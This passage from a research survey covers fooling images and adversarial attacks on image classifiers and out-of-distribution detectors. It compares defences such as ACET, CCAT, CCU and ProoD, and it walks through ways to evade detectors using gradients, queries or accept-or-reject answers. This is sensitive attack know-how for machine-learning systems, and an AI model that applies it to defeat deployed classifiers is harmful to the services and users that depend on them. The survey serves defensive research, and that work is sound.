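| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
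| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially altered noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

CEDA worked perfectly on noise but was almost useless on altered noise. It had apparently learned to recognise one kind of noise, much as the retrained AlexNet of 2014 seems to have learned the style of CPPN drawings. Only ACET kept confidence near 10%, which is an even split between the classes. Neither method reduced accuracy. Test error was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. On handwritten digits the extra attack was unnecessary, and CEDA's confidence on altered noise was 10.2%, against 16.2% for ACET.

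ACET did not reduce confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which are similar in style and size to those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes. Hein and colleagues say that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the familiar ones. Images of house numbers are smoother and simpler, which may bring them closer to blurred noise.

A second weakness appears when Hein and colleagues repeat their test with scaled and clipped static. After ACET, the house-number classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of these images, down from nearly all of them after ordinary training. The share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for digits and CIFAR-100. The typical scaling factor for the house-number classifier was about 50, which turns roughly 98% of the pixel values white. An attacker submitting such images to that classifier would need about two attempts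 on average to get a confident answer, without any search.

Nearly white images lie outside the neighbourhoods that ACET trains on, as do almost all possible images. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and one neighbourhood spans at most 60% of the range of each, so it contains at most 0.6³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁸¹, of all possible images. Training for 100 passes over 50,000 photographs uses five million noise images, whose neighbourhoods together cover less than one part in 10⁶⁷⁴. Any protection ACET gives outside these neighbourhoods depends on how the network generalises.

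### A target that fades with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from photographs instead of noise. Standard adversarial training alters photographs to fool the classifier and trains it to give the altered copies their original labels with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this demand for confidence was a mistake, because there is no sensible way to extend a confident label to inputs farther and farther away. Their method, CCAT, asks for less confidence as the alteration grows. The target for an altered photograph is

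λ × (100% on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (an even split), with λ = (1 − d/ε)^ρ,

where d is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is the limit during training. They set ρ to 10. With ten classes and an ε of 0.03, the targets are:

| Largest change | λ | Target for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 41.4% |
| 0.006 | 0.107 | 19.7% |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 10.1% |
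| 0.03 | 0 | 10.0% |

During training, the attack searches for the altered copy that receives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The network learns to split its confidence evenly among the classes at a distance of 0.03, in the hope that it will also do so at larger distances. After training, the classifier rejects every input whose confidence is below a threshold that 99% of correctly classified photographs pass.

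This also removes a conflict in adversarial training. If two photographs from different classes are close together, their neighbourhoods overlap, and adversarial training pushes the classifier towards two contradictory confident answers in the overlap. CCAT trains it to give something close to an even split there. Stutz and colleagues prove, for a toy problem with two points, that adversarial training must get one of them wrong while CCAT can get both right. On CIFAR-10, test error was 8.3% for ordinary training, 10.1% for CCAT and 16.6% for adversarial training with the same mix of clean and altered images.

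CCAT's caution has another drawback. When Stutz and colleagues added ordinary camera-style noise to test photographs, CCAT rejected all of them. They count this as a success, since a classifier that rejects everything makes no errors, but someone with a grainy camera might still want those photographs classified.

### Attacks that start from static

The test closest to a search for fooling images uses what Stutz and colleagues call distal adversarial examples. To make each one, they start with random static and follow the classifier's gradient towards higher confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 for digits or 0.03 for the other datasets. The table shows the share of these images that passed the threshold.

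| Training | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, half clean images | 100% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| CCAT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CCAT's training included no static, so the low confidence extended far beyond the altered photographs. On CIFAR-10, the attack could not raise confidence even to the threshold of about 40%. But the permitted change was small, a tenth of the limit in the ACET tests on CIFAR-10.

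This was a white-box test, and Stutz and colleagues report no black-box version of it. They did run black-box attacks on altered photographs, including gradient estimation (1,000 steps of 50 probes each, repeated from several starting points) and Square Attack (5,000 steps). The next table compares the gradient attack on CCAT with the best result from all the black-box attacks for each photograph. The figures are the share of accepted images that the classifier got wrong.

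| Dataset and largest change | White-box attack | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 63.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 72.6% | 87.4% |
| House numbers, 0.06 | 45.2% | 7.2% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 11.6% | 0.4% |

The query-only attack did badly on the two easier datasets, but on CIFAR-10 with the larger limit it beat the gradient attack, which has more information. This usually means the gradient attack is getting stuck, and other results also suggest this. On house numbers with a limit of 0.03, the error rate under the gradient attack was 23.3% when it started from the unaltered photograph but only 5.2% when it started from a random nearby point. The gradient attack also needed about 1,000 steps to work well, compared with 200 or fewer for adversarial training.

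CCAT makes confidence nearly flat over large regions, so an attack gets little guidance there. This protects against a weak attacker, but the zeros in the distal test could mean that the neighbourhoods contain no confident images or that the attack failed to find them. Distal attacks always start from random static, well away from the photographs where confidence is high.

### A limit on confidence from density

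A certificate avoids this ambiguity, because it proves an upper bound on confidence throughout a region, so no attack can exceed it there. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built the first such certificates for neural networks. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates two probability densities for an input x, one for familiar images, p(x | in), and one for outliers, p(x | out). It then mixes the network's answer with an even split over M classes:

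p(class | x) = [softmax × p(x | in) + (1/M) × p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + p(x | out)].

The output stays close to the network's own probabilities when the familiar density is much larger than the outlier density, but every class gets a probability of about 1/M when it is much smaller, however confident the network is. The mixing never changes which class is most probable.

The guarantee depends on keeping both densities simple. VAEs, GANs and flow models can't provide it, because nobody can control the densities they assign far from their data. Meinke and Hein used sums of 100 Gaussian bells for each density, and forced the outlier bells to be wider than the familiar ones. The wider bells always win in the end. Take a single number as the input, ten classes, and two bells with the same centre, a familiar one of width 1 and an outlier one of width 2. Even if the network is 100% certain, the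 mixed confidence is at most:

| Distance from the centre | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 15.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% |

Images have thousands of dimensions, which makes a narrow bell curve vastly taller at its centre than a wide one, so confidence near the training data can still approach 100%.

The same idea gives a bound for a whole ball of images with radius R. Meinke and Hein calculate the familiar density as if the input had moved R closer to every familiar bell, and the outlier density as if it had moved R away from every outlier bell. No single image can do both if the bells share a centre, so the bound overestimates the true maximum. For a ball of radius 1 at distance 6 in the example, the bound is 10.3% and the true maximum is 10.0%.

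They certified balls around images of static, making each ball as large as possible while keeping the confidence bound at 1.1 times an even split, which is 11% for ten classes. Then they used the same balls to test other methods. For each of 200 images of static, they ran a gradient attack with 500 steps and 50 random restarts to find the highest confidence inside the ball. The attack succeeded if that confidence was above the classifier's median confidence on familiar images. Outlier exposure, ACET and CCU all used tiny photographs from the web as outliers, so ACET here started from real pictures instead of noise.

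| Training | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6% | 23.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.873 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 24.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.953 |
| ACET | 6.1% | 25.2% | 0% | 3.5% | 0.869 |
| CCU | 5.8% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.942 |

The last column concerns unaltered photographs. Training with real outliers made outlier exposure and CCU clearly better at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, which training with noise had not done for ACET in 2018. ACET didn't improve even with real outliers. Its neighbourhoods around them may have been wide enough to include images much like the training photographs, in which case the network was being trained to be both confident and unsure about similar images. Hein and colleagues had warned of this kind of overlap and chosen noise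 partly to avoid it.

Outlier exposure failed on all the images of static once the attack could alter them, although its AUROC for CIFAR-10 on unaltered static was 0.988. Deep ensembles also failed every time, and dropout failed on at least 72% of the images for each dataset. Meinke and Hein reasonably conclude that tests on unfamiliar inputs should always search near each input for the worst case.

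Their claim that CCU loses no accuracy is nearly true on four of their five datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the test error rose by 2.6 percentage points. Training on outliers may account for about half of that increase, since outlier exposure alone added 1.4 points.

The certificate bounds confidence very tightly around noise images and far from the data, but it gives no useful bound where the in-distribution density exceeds the out-distribution density. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CCU and ACET have an average FPR95 under attack above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. These results are consistent with the proof, because images from other datasets can lie outside the certified balls even after an attacker has altered them.

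### Bounds that pass through the network

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf and colleagues certified an upper limit on a classifier's confidence for every image in a neighbourhood of a real outlier. They used interval bounds, which replace each pixel value with a range and work out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. The ranges of the logits give the upper limit on confidence, and training can lower it.

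Interval bounds are easy to compute but loose, because they treat the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two pixels a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and one class has the logit

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a),

while nine other classes have logits of 0. Each part can reach 0.2, so the interval method gives an upper limit of 0.4. But a − b and b − a can't both be positive, so the true maximum is 0.2. The certified limit on confidence is therefore 14.2%, when the highest confidence any image in the neighbourhood can get is 11.9%. The slack can accumulate with every layer, so a network has to keep its ranges narrow throughout to get a useful certificate. That makes training harder and tends to lower accuracy.

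The certificates cover every image that differs from a given outlier by no more than a fixed amount at any pixel. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the guarantees they trained for on one collection of outliers carried over to others, which is encouraging because a certificate for the training outliers alone would be of little use. Their method does not address the problem CCU had solved, where confidence grows far from the data.

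*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes ProoD, which combines the two approaches. It keeps CCU's mixture of a classifier's answer and an even split across the classes, but uses a small second network to score how familiar the input is. Only this network needs interval bounds, so the main classifier can be an ordinary one trained with outlier exposure. The tightness of the limit on confidence depends entirely on the second network. If its familiarity score is provably at most 30% throughout a neighbourhood of images, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 37%. If the bound on the score is 99%, the limit on confidence is 99.1%, which is too high for the certificate to be useful.

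ProoD keeps high test accuracy because the main classifier no longer has to satisfy the interval bounds itself. It detects unaltered outliers about as well as outlier exposure does, and it provably avoids the unlimited growth of confidence in ReLU networks. The drawback is that the guarantee comes from a separate, simpler model that distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

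More recent methods mostly offer no proofs and are instead designed to withstand stronger attacks in practice. SaGD, the sharpness-aware method from 2025, doesn't need a collection of outliers, while ATOM and a later robust method called ATD do. Under attack, SaGD outperformed ATD by at least 17% on CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, its FPR95 was 5 percentage points lower than ATD's for CIFAR-10 and about 12 points lower for CIFAR-100.

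Those tests use images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests ROSS, an addition to existing detectors that requires no retraining, on datasets up to ImageNet, but its adversarial tests also use only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ImageNet classifier typically takes in about 49 times as many numbers per image as a CIFAR-100 classifier and has ten times as many classes. SPOOF and the evolved patterns worked at that scale, so success on CIFAR is weak evidence that robust training would stop them.

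### Searches that can go anywhere

None of the tests in this section lets an attacker start from a blank image or a random latent code and search without restriction, guided by the classifier's scores. The closest is Hu and Pang's search through generated faces, which got past both outlier exposure and ATOM using only queries. That search could produce only faces, so an attacker who could use any image might do better.

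The tests of CCAT and CCU start from static, which is also an odd choice because SPOOF's simple search had the most trouble there. ACET's failures on nearly white images suggest that plain canvases are worth testing separately.

With ten classes, CCU's mixed confidence can reach 90% only if the familiar density is at least 8 times the outlier density, and 99% only if it is at least 89 times as large. Both densities are sums of Gaussians, and an attacker has to make their ratio high enough as well as make the network confident. The Gaussians use a distance measure that tolerates kinds of variation common in the training photographs, such as overall brightness, and penalises rare ones. Isolated bright pixels are rare in photographs, so SPOOF would probably do badly. Smooth patterns from a CPPN or a decoder look more promising.

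The search would also be hard to start, because in thousands of dimensions the ratio of the two densities can easily be 10⁻⁵⁰, and the service would then report 10% for every class to every digit it prints. Starting from a real photograph, as Borji did, avoids this, but the density ratio might fall too low before the picture becomes unrecognisable.

Interval certificates are a poor match for SPOOF because they cover only images that differ at most slightly from an outlier at each pixel, whereas SPOOF can take a pixel from black to full brightness in one step. A certificate around a black canvas would stop applying almost immediately. Widening the intervals doesn't help. SPOOF can set any pixel to any value, so the only set of intervals that contains all of its possible images is the whole image space, which also contains the photographs that the classifier is supposed to be confident about.

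## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs under attack (from 2017)

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and add an OOD detector. An attacker then needs an image that the classifier labels with high confidence and the detector accepts. In the formulas below, s(x) is the detector's score for input x. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs, and the detector accepts x if s(x) is at least a threshold τ.

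### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, s(x) = max pₖ(x), usually called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. It gives no protection against fooling images, because a search for a fooling image maximises this score.

ODIN, from 2017, divides the logits z by a temperature T of up to 1,000 before the softmax. It also nudges every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, since familiar images tend to respond more to such a nudge:

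s(x) = max softmax(z(x + ε × sign of the gradient) / T).

With K classes and a large T, the score without the nudge is about 1/K + (top logit − average logit) / (KT). It increases with the gap between the top logit and the average, and a search for a fooling image usually widens that gap.

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, s(x) = ln Σ exp(zₖ), in 2020. It depends on the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. The table shows the three scores for the imaginary cat photo from earlier, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and for the airplane photo, with logits −3, −9 and −10.

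| Score | Cat photo | Airplane photo |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.5% | 99.7% |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, no nudge | 33.37% | 33.48% |
| Energy | 2.41 | −3.00 |

Only the energy score ranks the airplane as less familiar, but an attacker can adapt to it. The energy score equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. At 99% confidence, the logarithm changes the score by only 0.01, so a confident image passes if its top logit is high enough. An attacker who can see the logits can maximise the chosen class's logit instead of its probability. If the service shows only probabilities, the attacker can't see how large the logits are, and a search that reaches high confidence by lowering the other classes' logits may produce images that the detector rejects.

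An image with the same features as a real photograph gets the same logits, and therefore the same score from any detector that uses only logits. Such a detector shares any error the classifier made before computing the logits. This happens without an attacker too. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores were no better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures from ImageNet photographs.

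### Distance in feature space

Other detectors use the features directly. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, is

s(x) = −min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ records how they vary within classes. Nearest-neighbour detectors do without the averages and use the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training image, with a minus sign.

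These scores can catch a fooling image whose features go far beyond the usual values for its class. For example, a two-class classifier might have one feature h and a logit gap of 2h, with familiar images of one class averaging h = 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An image with h = 15 gets almost 100% confidence, but the detector rejects it because it is ten standard deviations from the class average. An image with h = 5 gets 99.995% confidence and the best possible detector score. The detector limits how extreme the attacker's images can be, but the attacker can still get near-certain answers within that limit. This may be why a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of Borji's heavily altered photographs, which he had made without trying to evade it.

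Carlini and Wagner attacked a related detector in 2017. Its score is the average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(t)‖² / σ²) over training images t with the same label, where h(x) is the features of x, so the score is high when many of those images have similar features. The detector caught altered digits made by an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Adding a penalty for scores below the training median let the attack evade the detector, but increased the average change to the digits from 2.05 to 3.81 in pixel distance. On CIFAR-10 the attack didn't need the penalty, because 80% of the altered photographs scored higher than the originals.

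The attack on digits also worked without access to the defender's detector. The attacker built a copy of the detector from 5% of the training data, while the defender used the other 95%, and the changes to the digits were no larger than when the attacker had access. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives little protection if an attacker can get similar data.

### Would a density model expose fooling images?

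Later generative models make it possible to test the 2014 proposal that low density would expose fooling images. The score would be s(x) = ln p(x), which flow models such as Glow can calculate exactly. A flow turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same length through reversible steps, and

ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term measures how ordinary the code is. The second measures how much f stretches the space around x.

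In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10. The model assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs, and an even higher density to a plain image. The table is in bits per dimension, so lower figures mean higher densities.

| Input | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Random static | 15.773 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
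| Plain grey image | 0.589 |

The gap of 1.075 bits between house numbers and photographs applies to each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house-number image is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem. Averaging the densities from five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

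These figures support the 2014 proposal for static, which a density threshold would easily reject, but contradict it for a plain canvas, which the threshold would accept more readily than any photograph. The threshold would probably accept SPOOF's nearly black images too. SPOOF typically changed 1.25% of pixels for ResNet-50. If each changed pixel made itself and its eight neighbours as improbable as static, and a larger Glow behaved as this one does, the image would still average about 2.3 bits, which means a higher density than real photographs have. This estimate is rough, because isolated bright pixels could be even less probable than static.

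A defender can also reject inputs whose density is too high, which is roughly what the typicality test from 2019 does. The attacker then has to find an input whose density falls within a range, which isn't hard when the density is a single number. Static can have any contrast from zero, which gives a plain grey image, to full, and the density changes smoothly with contrast, so some contrast gives exactly 3.464 bits.

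Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, used gradients for this kind of evasion. They trained Glow on celebrity faces and altered a picture of a coloured spiral until its density matched that of a chosen face. They did this for 160 faces, and the two sets of densities were almost identical, though the pictures still looked like spirals. Serrà and colleagues' correction for visual complexity did not help (AUROC 0.500). The experiment shows that density is easy to control, but it does not show whether an attacker can easily control confidence at the same time, because the spirals did not also have to fool a classifier.

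### Why unfamiliar images can have high density

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to contrast. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel value follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Data with the same mean but variance u have an average log density of −0.919 − u/2. This is −1.419 for the training data and −1.169 for data with half the variance, so the less varied data get the higher density. House numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. The researchers proved, using an approximation, that a simplified Glow must give house numbers a higher density on average, whatever weights it learns. They could also raise an image's density by fading it towards grey, which an attacker could do without knowing anything about the model.

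*Resultant* (2024) reviews a more general account, which splits the average log density into two parts:

average of ln p over dataset q = −(distance from q to the model) − (entropy of q).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model fits q perfectly. If the training data have an entropy of 10 and a distance of 0, their average log-density is −10. A much simpler dataset with an entropy of 2 and a distance of 5 has an average log-density of −7, which is higher even though the dataset is further from the model.

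In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can give house numbers such high density yet never generate any because a high-density region can have so little volume that it contains almost no probability. They imagine a model in three dimensions that puts nearly all its probability on a flat disc and the rest on a thin needle. If the needle's share is 0.001, the disc's width and the needle's length are 1, and both are 0.0001 thick, then the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Simple images resemble the needle because they vary in fewer ways.

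Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image only if it has a high density and the model's distribution extends in many directions around it. This test matched or beat other detectors built on the same generative models. It should catch plain canvases, but an attacker would have only one more number to match.

Geometry doesn't explain why a model would assign high probability density to a narrow region containing images of house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar across many kinds of image. They improved detection by changing the architecture so that flows learn more about what an image shows.

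These explanations are largely compatible, but researchers disagree about whether a better density model would solve the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures don't prove the densities wrong, since typical samples need not have the highest density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even exact densities carry less information than people assume, because they depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, then 0.9 has a higher density than 0.1. Recording x⁴ instead of x changes the density to 1/(2x²), which reverses the order.

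Li and colleagues give an example in which a wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the correct one. Familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a variance of 1. The true density ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far below 0 ranks lower numbers as more familiar and reaches 0.921. It does better because its error happens to suit these unfamiliar inputs, and a defender can't choose such an error without knowing what the attacker will submit.

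*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order, in which familiar inputs get higher density than unfamiliar ones, without retraining the flow. The method compares each input with stored familiar examples and perturbs less similar inputs more, which lowers the density the flow assigns them. It still works when the flow receives only noise instead of the image. This suggests that the comparison does most of the detecting, so an attacker would have to defeat the comparison more than the flow.

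### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants class k and knows about the detector has to solve

maximise pₖ(x) over valid images x, subject to s(x) ≥ τ.

Carlini and Wagner treated "rejected" as an extra class, so that an existing attack could aim for a chosen class and avoid rejection at the same time. The extra class's logit is (D(x) + 1) × the largest ordinary logit, where D(x) is positive when the detector rejects x. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, the extra class's logit is 12 when D(x) = 0.5, so the input is rejected, and 4 when D(x) = −0.5, so the input gets an ordinary class.

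They used this adaptive attack on a detector network that had caught 98% of altered digits. It succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than on an undefended classifier. An attacker also defeated another network, which examined the classifier's inner layers, by training a separate copy and never querying the original. Up to 98% of the images that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

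If a service returns class probabilities and the detector's score, an attacker can use any of the score-based searches described earlier. With CMA-ES, for example, the attacker could rank accepted images by confidence and put rejected ones below them, ordered by s(x).

### Searching with accept-or-reject answers

A service is more likely to answer accepted inputs and simply refuse the rest. If the answer includes probabilities, the attacker can run SPOOF's search from an accepted image, keeping a change only if the service also accepts the changed image.

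The attacker can also proceed when the service reveals only whether it accepts an image. The label-only boundary attack described earlier can work here with "accepted" in place of the wrong label. The attacker starts from a photograph that the service accepts and moves it towards an unrecognisable picture that the service rejects. By testing small random changes near the boundary, the attacker learns which directions keep the image accepted, and continues until the image is unrecognisable or the query budget runs out.

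When the detector's score is the classifier's confidence, its answers also reveal whether that confidence is at least τ, which labels alone cannot. If τ is 90%, every accepted input has a confidence of at least 90%. Attackers can therefore learn when they have succeeded if a label-only service adds this detector. Acceptance by a feature-distance detector is weaker evidence of high confidence, although images with features close to a class average usually get high confidence.

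The attacker may not need a photograph to start from. Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 of over 60% for logit-based scores. At that rate, an attacker who submitted unfamiliar images at random would get one accepted in fewer than two tries on average. Those were natural images, however, and it would take longer to reach a chosen class or to get a completely unrecognisable picture accepted.

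A service could notice the search by counting rejected queries, without comparing any images. About half of the probes near the boundary would be rejected, compared with 5% of an ordinary customer's images under the usual threshold, so 100 queries would produce about 50 rejections instead of 5. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log queries and can slow down or cut off a suspicious user.

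### Attacks on recent detectors

Most researchers who attack detectors use gradients and make small changes to ordinary unfamiliar images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested how well a large, extensively pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, could detect CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Fort altered 128 of these photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. One of the detection scores was the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the whole training set. Another used CLIP to compare each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

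*RODEO* (2025) describes a detector trained to withstand attacks. In each test, the detector learned one CIFAR-10 class and had to flag the other nine. The table gives AUROC before and after each attack.

| Detector | Before | After | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (Fort) | 0.943 | 0.275 | Gradients |
| Mahalanobis (Fort) | 0.980 | 0.413 | Gradients |
| Relative Mahalanobis (Fort) | 0.971 | 0.718 | Gradients |
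| CLIP with class names (Fort) | 0.947 | below 0.10 | Gradients |
| *RODEO* | 0.874 | 0.702 | Gradients |
| *RODEO* | 0.874 | 0.856 | Black-box |

The best detectors on clean images were not the hardest to attack. Plain Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC before the attack but fell below 0.5 after it, so it ranked most of the altered images as more familiar than the real ones. The relative version kept a much higher AUROC of 0.718, but Fort used a basic attack of 30 fixed-size steps, and a stronger one might well lower that figure. Combining several detectors also helped.

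*RODEO*'s small drop under the black-box attack is weak evidence that it can resist query-only attacks. The gradient attack, which ran for 1,000 steps, found far more damaging images, so the black-box attack probably missed them. Among the studies covered so far, Hu and Pang's search through generated faces, which often got past ODIN, is still the clearest evidence that an attack can succeed using queries alone.

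An attacker can also make familiar images look unfamiliar, for instance to get a competitor's genuine pictures rejected. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, on a detector trained with outlier exposure, changes of at most 1/255 moved the scores of familiar CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and those of unfamiliar house numbers towards 1. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) recommends altering only the familiar or only the unfamiliar images in a test, since that is closer to real use.

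Liang and colleagues come closest to a search for fooling images. They started from static or a medical scan and used gradients to alter it until its features, logits or detection score matched those of a real photograph. They explain why such matches exist with a network whose only feature is the sum of two pixels. The inputs (0.3, 0.5) and (0.8, 0) both give 0.8, so later layers can't distinguish them. ResNet-18 reduces 150,528 input values to 512 features. If it did so in one linear step, the input could move in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing any feature.

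On ImageNet, changing each pixel value of a chest x-ray by about 1% of the brightness range could give it nearly the same features as a chosen photograph. The maximum softmax probability then separated real photographs from altered x-rays with an AUROC of 0.643, and from altered static with 0.500, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10, ODIN, outlier exposure and an ensemble of six networks all scored 0.500 against static altered to match the logits of each test photograph. Matching the logits also matched the confidence, so when the photograph had a confident label, the static was a fooling image that these detectors could not distinguish from it.

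Nine detectors failed or nearly failed. The exception was certified certain uncertainty (CCU), the method with proven limits on confidence. Liang and colleagues credit its use of pixel values instead of compressed features. That can't be the whole reason, because Glow doesn't compress images either. CCU's simple densities, which fall in a controlled way far from the data, probably matter as much.

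They also point out that this attack should fail against detectors that encode an image, rebuild it from the code and measure the error. If static has the same code as a photograph of a dog, the decoder produces the dog, which looks nothing like the static, so the error is large. An attacker would have to find an unfamiliar image that the decoder rebuilds well, and some autoencoders do rebuild such images well.

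Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, uses a VAE's latent codes themselves for detection. Unfamiliar images and altered photographs both tended to land in empty regions, or holes, of the latent space, and scores based on this distinguished them from familiar images. Gal and Smith had used such holes to find attacks. The detector would have to withstand an attacker who changes an input so that its code falls outside the holes, which is essentially what Liang and colleagues did to other encoders.

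Some strong attacks on a classifier also defeat its detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tests four newer add-on detectors (SCALE, NNGuide, GEN and ASH) on photographs altered by standard gradient attacks. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their AUROC was 0.58 to 0.63 under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It was about 0.002 under projected gradient descent, which keeps altering the photograph after the label has changed. The detectors rated nearly every photograph altered this way as more familiar than the unaltered ones. A search for inputs that the classifier labels with extreme confidence may also defeat these detectors, even if it isn't designed to.

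### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the problem, because a classifier's logits and features are not designed to show whether an input is familiar. Their airplane example illustrated this for logits, and their dog example for features. On ImageNet, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when distinguishing unfamiliar images from photographs containing objects of several classes.

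A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images tested how much information the features contain. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar examples, so its result is roughly the best they could achieve. It still made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of objects outside the 1,000 classes. Mahalanobis distance did much worse, but improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when limited to the most useful feature directions. The directions that helped on one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a defender can't choose them in advance.

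Adding a class for unfamiliar images has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

They also object to using epistemic uncertainty for detection. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty about its weights would vanish, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

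The case for current detectors is based on results from large pre-trained models. Telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was once among the hardest standard tests. Fort cites an AUROC of about 0.96 for people on this task, and the pre-trained transformer with Mahalanobis distance reached 0.980. Training on many kinds of image can lead a model to learn what separates a dog from a cat even if its final task doesn't require it. This weakens the objection about missing features.

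Li and colleagues accept that pre-training helps, but they compared 54 models and found slow progress on the hardest cases. With features from the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and actual detectors did worse.

Some of Li and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI, but SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting them may be correct. Li and colleagues say that for many uses a classifier should classify such inputs rather than reject them. They are more convincing about inputs that have no correct label, which include most fooling images.

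The dispute matters less for an attacker who searches. Pre-trained features reduce the share of ordinary unfamiliar images that pass, but Fort's attack defeated those same features with changes too small to see. The benchmarks don't measure resistance to such attacks. Li and colleagues' 2025 ImageNet comparisons use images of objects, textures, plants and animals that nobody had altered to evade a detector, and Kim's 2026 results also come from standard benchmarks. *RODEO* does include attacks, but they start from ordinary photographs of other classes rather than from a blank canvas or a random latent code.
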